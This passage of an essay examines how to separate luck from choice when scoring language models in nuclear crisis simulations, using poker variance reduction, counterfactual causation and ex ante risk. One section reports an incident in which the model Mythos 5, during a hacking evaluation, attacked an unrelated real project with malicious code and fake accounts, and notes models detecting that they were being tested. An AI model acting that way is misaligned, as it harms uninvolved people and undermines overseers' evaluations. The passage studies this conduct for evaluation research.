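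A scripted opponent avoids the problem but is less realistic. Researchers can also run the opponent on their own computer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) finds that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly if it handles one request at a time. For hosted models, it measures and reports how often a repeated request leads to the same action, which is better than assuming that a seed worked.

### Subtracting luck from a poker score

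Pairing has to be planned before the games begin, but a luck-adjusted score can be calculated afterwards if the log contains every draw and its probability. The method comes from poker, where luck can hide even a large difference in skill. In one match, four professionals beat the program Claudico over 80,000 hands by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

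Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, introduced DIVAT, which uses knowledge of all the cards to judge a player's decisions against those of a reasonable baseline strategy. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed a more general method. It needs a value function *V*, which estimates from any position how the game will end. After each chance event, the program subtracts the change in estimated value minus its expected change. The value before the event appears in both and cancels out, which leaves

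adjusted score = *R* − sum over draws of [*V*(after the draw) − average of *V* over all possible draws]

where *R* is the actual result. A player who gets better cards than average loses points, and one who gets worse cards gains some.

The adjustment does not change the long-run average score, even if *V* is a poor estimate. Suppose a draw has results 1 to *n*, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and estimated values *V*₁ to *V*ₙ. The average to subtract is *p*₁*V*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*V*ₙ. The value after the draw has the same average, because result *i* happens with probability *p*ᵢ. The term in brackets therefore averages zero whatever the values are, and so does the sum over all draws. As a result, a player cannot raise its average score by choosing moves to exploit the estimate.

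In the toy game, a good value function counts an accident as one extra rung. Accidents add 0.1 rungs in expectation, so the program subtracts 0.9 from the executed rung after an accident and adds 0.1 otherwise. Bold then scores 2.1 when it chooses rung 2 and 3.1 when it chooses rung 3, whether or not an accident occurs. The correction reduces the variance of Bold's score from 0.34 to 0.25 and leaves its average at 2.6.

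Now suppose the value function wrongly counts an accident as five rungs. Bold's average is still 2.6, but the variance rises to 1.69, five times that of the raw score. The guarantee covers only averages, so the adjusted score for a single game can fall below the bottom of the ladder. It is −1.5 when Bold chooses rung 2 and has an accident.

With a good value function, adjustment can do more than pairing. Reckless, the agent that always chooses rung 3, is useful for comparison here.

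| Variance of the difference | Separate draws | Shared draws | Luck-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and Cautious, executed rung | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bold and Cautious, war or no war | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| Bold and Reckless, war or no war | 0.1375 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |

An accident leads to war only after an agent chooses rung 3, so agents that share the same accident draw can still get different results. The value function replaces each war or escape with the risk of war that came with the agent's choice, which is 10% for rung 3 and zero for rung 2.

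Adjustment removes the variation that accidents cause, but not their average effect. Bold's average chosen rung is 2.5, and its adjusted average of 2.6 still includes that effect. Adjustment therefore can't replace counting chosen actions.

### How many games the method saves

Burch and colleagues tested their method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, played by a program against a copy of itself. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation.

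| | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | 26.0 | 100% |
| Corrected for chance events only | 21.3 | 67% |
| AIVAT, with one player's strategy known | 8.1 | 10% |

Correcting for the cards alone reduced the number of hands needed by about a third. To achieve the tenfold reduction, AIVAT also treats a player's own random choices as draws, which is possible only if the researcher knows the probability of each choice. It then averages over the private cards the player could have held.

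The smaller saving is the better guide for crisis simulations because their designers know the odds of an accident but not the odds of each move a language model might make. Designers could estimate the odds of each move by freezing a turn and sampling the model many times, but this would require many more requests. The correction would still average zero as long as the samples were fresh, because it needs only an unbiased estimate of the average value.

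How much AIVAT helps also depends on the quality of its value function. In a much smaller poker game, with a nearly perfect value function, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. The reduction fell to between 48% and 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random, because the value function did not fit that style of play.

Correcting scores for luck can change the verdict on an agent as well as make it more precise. Kim and Sandholm (2026) note in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that the poker program Pluribus lost money overall in its experiment against five human players at a time, but its AIVAT-adjusted results showed that it was the better player.

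The same paper shows that the method is easy to abuse. The proof that the average stays correct assumes that the value function is fixed before anyone sees the results. Kim and Sandholm instead tuned one to the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played. In one experiment, every player at the table appeared to be winning by a wide margin, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. In another, they tuned one function to make a player appear to be winning and a second to make the same player appear to be losing, both with overwhelming statistical confidence. A researcher could make a favoured model look calm in the same way, so researchers should publish the value function before the evaluation begins.

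### Learning what was luck

The poker methods need a list of chance events and their odds. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Thomas Mesnard and colleagues at DeepMind, proposed a way for a program to learn which later events were luck. Training methods often judge an action by comparing its result with a baseline, which is what the agent could expect from that position. Mesnard and colleagues use a hindsight baseline, which also accounts for what happened after the action.

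In the toy game, Bold's ordinary baseline is its 5% chance of war. A hindsight baseline that includes the accident is 50% if one happened and zero if not. Counting a war as 1 and no war as 0, rung 3 scores 0.5 worse than the hindsight baseline after an accident, and rung 2 scores 0.5 better. Without an accident, both rungs match the baseline. On average, rung 3 still scores 0.1 worse than rung 2, which is correct, but using the hindsight baseline reduces the variance of rung 3's score from 0.09 to 0.0225.

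The hindsight information used in the baseline must not reveal what the agent chose. War can happen only if Bold picked rung 3, so the fact that war occurred reveals that choice. A baseline that included this fact would predict war with certainty, and the choice would get no blame. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train the hindsight information to contain nothing about the agent's action. This is difficult in a crisis game, where almost everything the opponent does afterwards is partly a response to the agent.

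### What crisis simulations lack

Nobody has a good value function for escalation. A poker program can learn to estimate each position's value fairly well by playing against itself. A crisis simulation would need an estimate of how a conflict is likely to end from any rung, on any turn, between any two opponents. An accident might frighten both sides into backing down, so a higher rung now could predict a lower one later.

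A researcher could estimate the values by playing each position forward many times, but this would take a lot of computation. Payne's tournament had at least 268 nuclear-level actions, most with four possible results once accidents are included. Ten continuations from each result would mean about ten thousand partial games, all to improve the scores from 21 full games. Playing more full games would take less computation. A simple formula fitted to earlier games makes more sense, since a poor formula would only make the scores less precise.

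The choice of *R*, the result that the score measures, has no such protection. In poker, everyone agrees that *R* is chips. Rivera and colleagues gave nuclear use 60 points and de-escalation −2, so in a summed score thirty acts of de-escalation cancel out one nuclear attack. Other people might care only whether anyone used a nuclear weapon, or only whether all-out war broke out.

These choices determine how much luck an agent had. In Payne's game, an accident can turn a threat into a tactical strike, or several strikes into all-out war. If the score measures whether anyone used nuclear weapons, the first kind of accident can decide it and the second has no effect. If the score measures all-out war, the second kind decides it, and the first matters only if it makes such a war more likely later.

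## Asking what would have happened: attributing a single outcome

Luck shares and luck-adjusted scores describe an agent over many games, so a researcher cannot use them to determine whether the agent or an accident caused the war in one particular game. That requires working out how the same game would have gone with one thing changed.

### The but-for test

To decide what caused a single event, lawyers often use the but-for test, under which an event is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose Bold, the toy-game agent that picks rung 2 or rung 3 at random, picks rung 3, and an accident raises the game to rung 4, which is war. The game would have ended on rung 3 if there had been no accident, or if Bold had picked rung 2 and the accident had raised the game from there. The choice and the accident each pass the test, so "Bold caused the war" and "an accident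 caused the war" are both true.

The test requires specifying what Bold would have chosen instead, because "without Bold's choice" is otherwise undefined. The alternative is obvious here because Bold only ever picks two rungs, but it is not obvious on a 30-rung ladder.

### Infer the draws, change one thing, rerun

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave such questions a mathematical form, the structural causal model. It has an equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its causes and, where chance plays a part, a random input. For the toy game, let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be random numbers between 0 and 1.

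- Choice: *C* = 3 if *U*₁ is below 0.5, otherwise 2
- Accident: *A* = 1 if *U*₂ is below 0.1, otherwise 0
- Executed rung: *E* = *C* + *A*
- War happens if *E* = 4

All the chance is in *U*₁ and *U*₂, so once their values are fixed, the game can go only one way. Pearl's method for answering "what if Bold had chosen rung 2?" has three steps.

1. Infer the draws. The log shows rung 3 and an accident, so *U*₁ was below 0.5 and *U*₂ was below 0.1.
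2. Change one thing. Replace the equation for the choice with *C* = 2 and leave the others alone.
3. Rerun the game with the inferred draws. The accident still happens, so the executed rung is 3 and there is no war.

A researcher who skips the first step and draws a new accident measures how dangerous a choice usually is. After a choice of rung 3, for example, a new draw leads to war 10% of the time. The counterfactual instead keeps the bad luck that this game had. Counterfactual replay does the same in a full simulation by loading a logged game at some point, changing one thing, and running it forward.

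### When another cause stands ready

The but-for test can miss an obvious cause. Suppose the toy game lasts several turns, and war starts on turn 5 because Bold chooses rung 3 and an accident happens. Another accident is scheduled for turn 6, when Bold would have chosen rung 3 again, so without the accident on turn 5, war would have started one turn later. The accident on turn 5 therefore fails the but-for test for "the game ended in war", even though it started the war.

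Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a theory of actual causation to handle such cases. Under the version in Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016), an event is a cause if changing it would have prevented the outcome while some other facts of the analyst's choosing stayed as they really were, and if no smaller part of the event passes the same test. In the real game, the accident on turn 6 never took effect because the war had already ended the game. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the accident on turn 5, there is no war, so the accident on turn 5 is a cause.

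In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure called the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. In their election example, if a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

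The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a coalition, divides an outcome among events so that their shares add up to the whole. The analyst starts from a baseline, adds the real events one at a time, and records how much each one contributes. An event's share is its average contribution over all possible orders. In the toy game, the baseline is rung 2 and no accident. If we add the choice first, war occurs only once we add the accident, so the accident gets all the credit. In the other order, the choice gets it. Each therefore has a share of one half.

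These methods' results differ most clearly when we compare Bold's war with a case in which two states launch all-out attacks on the same turn and either attack alone would have been enough for all-out war.

| | Bold's choice and the accident (both needed) | Two launches (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both pass | Neither passes |
| Actual causation (2016 version) | Each is a cause | The pair is the cause, and each launch is part of it |
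| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley share | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Earlier versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition count each launch as a cause by itself. The Shapley shares are the same in both columns, so they don't show whether one change would have prevented the war. The degrees of responsibility do show this, but they add up to 2 in Bold's game, so they aren't portions of a total.

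Shapley shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides up luck. Suppose an accident involves two random draws, one for whether it happens and one for how many rungs it adds, and war occurs only if both go badly. If the analyst counts the draws as separate events, the agent and the two draws each get a third, so the agent's share falls from a half to a third although the agent did nothing different. For a single war, I would trust the but-for answers, with their alternatives stated, more than any percentage.

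### GPT-5.2's turn 19

In the Regime Survival game of Payne's tournament, an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice on turn 19 by three rungs, from several tactical nuclear strikes (725) to all-out nuclear war (1000). We can apply the same three-rung jump to other choices.

| Choice on turn 19 | Executed without an accident | Executed with the same accident |
|---|---|---|
| 80, major conventional operations | 80 | 80 (the accident rule does not apply) |
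| 125, nuclear weapons under consideration | 125 | 350, a nuclear threat |
| 350, a nuclear threat | 350 | 725, several tactical strikes |
| 450, one tactical strike | 450 | 850, a threat to cities |
| 575, a strike on a homeland base | 575 | 950, a last warning |
| 725, several tactical strikes | 725 | 1000, all-out nuclear war |

The choice and the accident both pass the but-for test for all-out war on that turn, because removing the accident or replacing the choice with any lower rung would have prevented the war. But without the accident, GPT-5.2 would still have carried out several nuclear strikes. If it had instead chosen 80, its action on the previous turn, it would have used no nuclear weapons and the accident could not have happened, so its choice was a cause of the accident as well as of the war.

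The answer changes if we ask what caused GPT-5.2 to carry out a nuclear strike of any kind. The accident fails the but-for test, since GPT-5.2's choice of 725 was already a strike. If the only alternative we consider is 350, the choice fails too, because the accident would have turned that threat into 725. The choice and the accident were each enough without the other, as with the two launches. If we consider 80 or 125 as the alternative, the choice passes again.

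Because of an oddity in the rule, a lower choice does not always lead to less destruction in the counterfactual game. In the table, with this accident, a choice of 350 ends in several nuclear strikes, while the more aggressive choice of 450 ends in a threat with no detonation.

Shapley shares for this turn depend heavily on the alternative choice used for comparison. Suppose we divide up the rise in the ladder value from that choice's value to 1000.

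| Alternative choice | Share of GPT-5.2's choice | Share of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85% | 15% |
| 350 | 50% | 50% |
| 575 | 24% | 76% |

Nothing in the game makes one of these alternatives correct. A critic of GPT-5.2 could pick 80 and a defender could pick 575, and both would calculate the accident's share correctly. The claim that "the accident was 15% responsible" is therefore close to meaningless unless the alternative is stated. The ladder values also come from Payne's own scale and don't measure harm.

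The size of the random jump may not be clear from the log, as in GPT-5.2's other accidental war, in the First Strike Fear scenario. GPT-5.2 chose 950, one rung below the top of the ladder. If the program cuts off jumps at the top, a jump of one, two or three rungs would have produced the same record. Had GPT-5.2 chosen 850, a jump of one rung would have stopped at 950, while a longer jump would still have meant all-out war. If the three sizes are equally likely, the probability of war would have been two in three after a choice of 850, one in three after 725, and zero after 575.

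### What the log can answer and what needs a replay

Everything in the turn 19 table is arithmetic, partly because both sides in Payne's game act at the same time. Gemini picked its action before it could see GPT-5.2's, so a different choice by GPT-5.2 could not have changed Gemini's action on that turn.

It is harder to say whether there would have been all-out war later in the game. The game ended on turn 19, one turn before its deadline. No model ever surrendered, and the rule that ends a game when both sides choose all-out war (1000) did not apply because GPT-5.2 did not choose it. The game must therefore have ended because one side had a territorial lead of five points. If the program moves territory before it resolves accidents, the game would have ended on turn 19 even without the accident, leaving no later turn on which to start an all-out war. Running the public code on the logged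 actions would confirm this without new model output.

A lower choice, by contrast, would have gained GPT-5.2 less territory, because a side gains territory in proportion to how far its action exceeds its opponent's. Whether the lead would still have reached five points can be calculated from the territory formula and Gemini's logged action. If it would not, the game would have gone to turn 20, and only a replay can show what the models would have done then. GPT-5.2 had written that turn 19 "must set conditions for Turn 20", so it might well have escalated on the last turn instead.

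A replay from turn 20 would give a range of results because both models sample their answers at random, so a researcher would have to run it many times and report how often all-out war followed. These replays are possible only while the providers still serve the model versions that played. Replaying an earlier accident exactly, say on turn 6, is even harder because every later choice by either side might have been different.

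Payne recorded 90 fields for each turn, including the choices, the forecasts, the military balance and the accidents. The list of categories does not include the random numbers behind the accidents. Recording them would have taken almost no effort and would have documented the size of the jump in First Strike Fear.

### Different causal models can fit the same data

The main objection to counterfactual attribution is that records of what happened do not determine what would have happened. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) notes that several causal models can match the same observed behaviour but give different counterfactuals.

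Suppose GPT-5.2 rated the risk of miscalculation as high on turn 19, which made the probability of an accident 15% under Payne's accident rule. An accident then happened. We want to know whether it would still have happened if GPT-5.2 had rated the risk as low, which would have made the probability 5%.

One way to program the rule is to draw a single number between 0 and 1 and cause an accident if it is below the rate. We know that the number was below 0.15, so there is a one in three chance that it was also below 0.05 and would have caused an accident under a "low" rating too. Another way is to draw a separate number for each possible rating. The number for "high" then carries no information about the number for "low", and the chance of an accident under "low" is 5%. The two programs give different answers, but they produce accidents at exactly the same rates in every game, so we could not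 tell which one is running by logging more games.

This objection is severe in medicine because nobody can look up the random inputs behind a patient's recovery. The designer of a simulation, however, wrote the equations and can log the random draws. If the code uses a single random number, its logged value shows whether the accident would have happened without the high rating, so no assumption is needed.

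The reply covers accidents, dice, and any other random draw the simulation makes, but not the language models' sampling, which usually happens on a provider's computers.

### What the model would have chosen

Suppose Bold read an alarming briefing and chose rung 3, and we want to know whether it would have done so after a calmer one. Tests show that the calmer briefing lowers its probability of choosing rung 3 from 50% to 30%. At least three causal models fit those figures.

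| How the random inputs work | Chance that Bold would still have chosen rung 3 |
|---|---|
| Bold escalates if one number is below 0.5 (alarming) or below 0.3 (calm) | 60% |
| Each briefing has its own independent number | 30% |
| Bold escalates if one number is below 0.5 (alarming) or above 0.7 (calm) | 0% |

The last model seems perverse because it implies that in some games the calm briefing would have made Bold escalate when the alarming one did not. Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proposed a way to rule out this kind of reversal. The method gives each option a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, then chooses the option with the highest score. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, because each option is then chosen with exactly its correct probability.

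To answer a counterfactual question, the researcher samples sets of random numbers under which the real choice would have won, changes the probabilities, and checks which option wins. For Bold, this gives 60%. The model is attractive because it has counterfactual stability, which means that the real choice stays the same unless the change makes some other option more likely relative to it. For example, if Bold had chosen rung 2 after the alarming briefing, it would certainly have chosen rung 2 after the calm one.

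Stability is a reasonable assumption, but no experiment on Bold's choices could distinguish the 60% from the 30%, because a researcher can never observe the same random moment under both briefings.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) applies the Gumbel-max idea to the tokens a language model writes. In its example, a model writes a story about a captain called Lyra, and the method generates how the story would have unfolded with a captain called Maeve. A model doesn't store the random numbers behind its earlier tokens, so rerunning it with the new name would change the sampling noise too. The method keeps the noise the same and changes only the name. It works with any language model, needs no extra training, and adds almost no computation to ordinary generation. The paper uses it to look for bias.

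A researcher could study a crisis game in the same way, such as by changing the name of the rival state in an agent's history and generating its reasoning again with the same noise. But the method needs access to the sampling step, which providers of hosted models rarely allow. It may also become less reliable over a long answer. If the change makes one sentence of the answer a word longer, the noise at each later position applies to a different word, much as a shared seed stops matching events once two games diverge.

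Even a perfect record of the noise would have limited value for judging an agent. Two sampling programs can give Bold the same probabilities but use their random numbers differently. The counterfactual would then depend on which program the provider installed, even though Bold's policy is the same under both. For the agent's own choices, it is usually better to sample the changed situation many times and report the new rate (30% for Bold) than to claim to know what the agent would have done on that one occasion.

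### Effects that pass through other agents

An early move in a crisis often leads to war only because of how others respond. If Alpha strikes a base, Beta retaliates, and war follows, the but-for test counts Alpha's strike as a cause but does not show whether it led to war by provoking Beta or by changing the military situation.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou and others, 2023) proposes a way to measure the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents. The researcher keeps the original action but gives the later agents the actions they would have taken after the alternative. The resulting change in the outcome is the effect that passed through those agents. The paper reports that the method was still effective in an experiment that violated its theoretical assumptions.

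Triantafyllou and colleagues later used this idea to split the whole effect of an action. The total counterfactual effect is the expected outcome under the alternative action minus the outcome that really occurred. They divide it into two parts:

total effect = effect through later agents' actions − reverse state effect

The reverse state effect compares two imagined games in which the later agents act as they would have after the alternative action. One game keeps the original action, and the other replaces it with the alternative. The difference between their results measures how much of the effect runs through the state of the world instead of through anyone's decisions. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among individual agents, and divides the environment's part among the states at different times according to how much each state helps to predict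 the result.

The method was tested in two simulations. In one, two trained agents in a grid world followed instructions from a language model. The effect through the agents and the effect through the state, each measured from the real game, did not add up to the total effect in this simulation, which is why the formula uses the reverse effect.

The other was a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which a clinician and an AI assistant treated a patient together. In one case where the treatment failed, the clinician had followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead given drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had about an 82% chance of success. Of the effect of this change, 45.6% came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% from its direct influence on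 the patient's condition.

The percentages are more precise than the method can justify. They depend on assumptions about the hidden random inputs, including noise monotonicity, which limits how those inputs can affect the outcome. Researchers can't check the percentages with a real patient, but they could check the environment's contribution in a simulator that logs its random draws.

The formula also attributes all of the interaction between the agents' responses and the state of the environment to the agents. Suppose that war between Alpha and Beta happens only if Alpha's strike has committed its forces and Beta retaliates, and that Beta would not have retaliated if Alpha had held back. With Alpha's strike but no retaliation, there is no war. The method therefore assigns the whole effect to Beta's response and none to the committed forces, although the war needed both. If the researcher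 measured the effect through the state first, the whole effect would be assigned to the environment instead. An escalation study that uses this split should report it in both orders.

### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a large set of replays in October 2026. That July, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to its task. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs of the evaluation, so the outcome varied from run to run.

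During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers generated such a summary at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another program, with no internet access, made up realistic responses to the model's commands.

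The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. So in the replays, the lack of that evidence was not a but-for cause of the attack. A section explicitly telling the model not to attack reduced attacks to three of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

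Järviniemi and colleagues also changed the agent. They gave the same summary to other models, and all of them except Opus 5.5 continued the attack at least some of the time. These models took over a plan that Mythos 5 had already made, so the result doesn't show that almost any model in its place would have done the same. In a separate evaluation with 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5, which had often continued the attack from the summary, never did. The scenarios differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the result of a replay clearly depends on where it starts. In an escalation game, replacing the agent on the last turn tests only that turn, not the choices that led to it.

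These replays differ from the original run in that they use a summary instead of the full history, simulated responses instead of the real internet, and newly sampled model outputs. Repeating each condition shows how often an edit changes the behaviour, which is a sounder result than a claim about what Mythos 5 would have done on that day in July.

A replay can also fail because the agent recognises it as a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it too often noticed that its surroundings were simulated. They also suspect Opus 5.5 held back partly because it realised it might be in a test.

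## Judging an agent by the risks it chose

A replay can show that a war required both an agent's choice and an accident, but we still have to decide how much the choice should count against the agent. A researcher can score the action the agent chose, the outcome that followed, or the ex ante risk, meaning the probability of a bad outcome at the moment of choice.

### The same agents under three scoring rules

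In the toy game, war happens only if an agent picks rung 3 and an accident (a 10% chance) follows. Reckless always picks that rung, Bold picks it half the time, and Cautious never does.

| | Chooses war | Games that end in war | Ex ante risk of war in each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Never | 0% | 0% |
| Bold | Never | 5% | 0% or 10%, depending on its choice |
| Reckless | Never | 10% | 10% |

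A good log records exactly which actions an agent chose, and a researcher can score them without knowing the odds of an accident. These choices are also the only direct evidence of whether an agent would start a war deliberately. But none of these three agents ever chooses war, so counting chosen wars would make Reckless look as safe as Cautious.

Outcomes matter most to the people who live with them. They also reflect dangers whose odds nobody knows, such as an opponent who panics at a threat. Counting wars ranks the three agents correctly over enough games, but Reckless has an 11% chance of finishing 21 games without a war.

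Scoring by ex ante risk removes luck, as a luck-adjusted score does, and gives Reckless 10% in every game. But the score depends on the designer's guesses. If the designer cut the accident rate to 1%, Reckless's score would fall to 1% with no change in its behaviour. It is also impossible to calculate the full risk of a move in a long crisis, because that would require the odds of every later reaction. The calculations below for Payne's nuclear crisis game cover only the accident rule's possible effects on the turn when the move is made.

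### The threat that leaves something to chance

Nuclear strategists have long distinguished choosing a risk from choosing a result. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked how a state could credibly threaten a war that would also ruin the state itself, since an opponent may doubt that it would ever launch. His answer was that the state could do something that might lead to war and give up full control over whether war follows. Similarly, someone in a rowing boat whose threat to drown everyone is hard to believe can make the danger credible by starting to rock the boat.

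In the purest version, a state switches on a box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and one result sets off total war. The state tells its opponent the odds and shows that nobody can stop the wheel until the opponent complies. If each spin has a 1% chance of starting the war, the chance of war within thirty days is 26%.

Although the state did not choose war on the day the box goes off, it chose the odds and started the wheel. It is therefore fully responsible for the risk, including on all the days when nothing happens. Schelling adds that surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to decide that the game is safe. Likewise, a researcher who sees an agent threaten a nuclear strike without disaster following has no reason to decide that the threat was safe.

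Taking some risk may be defensible. Schelling points out that if a threat carries a one-in-twenty chance of war and the opponent ignores it, the odds are still nineteen to one that both sides escape. A state that had threatened certain war would have to start the war or back down. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis, but add that a strategist should keep the threat as small as possible because the threatened action may happen by accident.

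By that standard, the three threats at 850 or 950 that came before any nuclear use in Payne's tournament were too large. They gained no more territory than a threat at 350 would have at that stage, and no accident could have turned a threat at 350 into all-out war. The models may not have known about the accident rule, though.

Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), argue that a risk of catastrophe does not require leaders to lose control entirely, because chance still leaves some room for choice. They trace the risk to accidents, leaders' self-control, and leaders' control of others. A programmed accident imitates only the first. If a model escalates erratically under pressure, that is part of its policy.

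RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among security scholars, points out that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. Nobody knows how large that possibility is in a real crisis. In a simulation the designer sets it, so an ex ante risk of 10% in the game is not an estimate of the risk in a real crisis.

### Moral luck

Many people would still judge an agent more harshly if its risks led to war than if the same risks happened not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Luck* describes two normally careful drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one driver hits a child who is in the road. Most people blame that driver more, although both were equally careless.

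Nagel (1976), in *Moral luck*, and Bernard Williams, in a paper of the same year, argued that such judgments conflict with another belief most of us hold, that people are responsible only for what they can control. *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, a chapter in the textbook Introduction to Ethics, calls this belief the control principle. Someone who accepts it without exception would score the two drivers equally, unlike someone who thinks a death changes what a driver has to answer for.

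An evaluator doesn't need to settle that dispute. In everyday life, a crash is evidence of carelessness, because we rarely know how careless a driver was, and careless drivers crash more often. In a simulation with a full log, we know what the agent chose and what the odds were. If Reckless chooses rung 3 and war follows, we learn nothing more from the war about what Reckless will do next time. An evaluation meant to predict an agent's behaviour should therefore ignore the result of the random draw, even if a court would consider it.

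Luck can also make an agent's decisions look better than they were. Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who abandons his family to paint without knowing whether he will succeed, and thought that we would judge the decision differently depending on how the paintings turned out. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline, often after extreme nuclear threats or strikes. A table of wins counts those gambles as full successes without showing how dangerous they were.

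Scoring an agent by the risks it chose removes luck in how things turn out, which Nagel called resultant luck, but not luck in the situations the agent faces, which he called circumstantial luck. For example, ten of Gemini's 14 entries in the tournament had a deadline, compared with six of Claude's, so Gemini more often faced the condition under which GPT-5.2 escalated most.

### The risk on each rung of Payne's ladder

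Let *p* be the probability of an accident on a given turn. Suppose that jumps of one, two and three rungs are equally likely, and that a jump past the top of the ladder stops at 1000, all-out nuclear war. From 950, all three jumps reach 1000, so the risk of all-out war is *p*. From 850, two jumps reach it, so the risk is 2*p*/3, and from 725, only one does, so the risk is *p*/3. Lower choices cannot lead to all-out war on the same turn.

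The same method gives the risk that a threat or a demonstration becomes a nuclear strike. The table uses a *p* of 10%, the rate for a medium risk rating.

| Chosen action | Chance that an accident makes it a nuclear strike of any kind | Chance that an accident makes it all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0% | 0% |
| 175 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 250 | 6.7% | 0% |
| 350 | 10% | 0% |
| 450 or 575 | Already a strike | 0% |
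| 725 | Already a strike | 3.3% |
| 850 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 950 | 10% | 10% |

Schelling compared Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each more likely than the last to set off a general war. The top of Payne's ladder works in much the same way.

Payne's paper doesn't give the odds of each jump size, so the calculation needs checking against the published code. If half of all jumps were one rung, a third were two and a sixth were three, the risk would still be *p* from 950, but only *p*/2 from 850 and *p*/6 from 725.

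### What Claude and GPT-5.2 risked

The 29% to 65% chance that Claude would have at least one accidental all-out war assumes that Claude chose all ten of its 850s. Payne does not report how many it chose.

Claude probably chose most of its ten 850s. An accident can produce an 850 only from 450, 575 or 725, and only with one jump size from each, so the chance is at most 5% per choice. According to Payne's tables, Claude acted at 450 or above on 12 turns that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of its 14 entries could raise that total to at most 26. Accidents should therefore explain about one of the ten 850s, and probably fewer. Payne also quotes Claude's reasons for choosing this threat in three games. If Claude chose only eight of the ten, the chance of an accidental war was still between 24% and 57%.

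Payne describes 850 as a ceiling that Claude never passed. Any accident from 850 leads to 950 or 1000, so no accident can have happened when Claude chose 850. If Claude chose 850 ten times, the probability of having no accidents would be 60% with low ratings, 35% with medium ratings and 20% with high ratings. Claude showed real restraint by never choosing 1000, but it also needed some luck to avoid passing 850 by accident.

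We can score GPT-5.2 in a similar way, because Payne's tables give its highest action in each of its eight entries with a deadline. After we replace the two accidental 1000s with the actions GPT-5.2 had chosen, the list is 450 once, 725 three times, 850 once and 950 three times. Adding up the risks of these eight actions gives the expected number of accidental wars.

| | Choices counted | Expected accidental wars, for *p* from 5% to 15% | Actual |
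|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 850, ten times | 0.33 to 1.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | The highest in each entry with a deadline | 0.23 to 0.70 | 2 |

This comparison is rough because GPT-5.2's total counts only one turn of each game, and accidents may have raised some of the other figures. Still, the two models seem to have run risks of a similar size. With the choices listed for GPT-5.2, two or more accidental wars would happen only 2% to 15% of the time.

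Gemini's deliberate launch counts as one expected war, the same as ten threats at 850 with the highest accident rate. I would judge the launch more harshly than the ten threats, and many people would probably agree. That is a good reason to report an agent's chosen actions alongside the risk.

### Exposure to accidents

The accident rule applies only when an agent acts at 125 or above, so the number of accidents an agent has depends partly on its own choices. With an accident rate of 10%, an agent that makes nuclear threats on 20 turns would average two accidents, and one that makes them on four turns would average 0.4. Payne uses this to explain why State A had most of the accidents in the tournament.

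But an accident count is a poor measure of danger, because it leaves out the rung at which each accident happens. An agent that stays at 125 for 40 turns will have four accidents on average, none of which can go beyond a nuclear threat. An agent that spends four turns at 950 will have only 0.4 accidents on average, but it has a 34% chance of starting an all-out war. GPT-5.2 came close to the first pattern in its 40-turn game against itself, where neither side went above 125.

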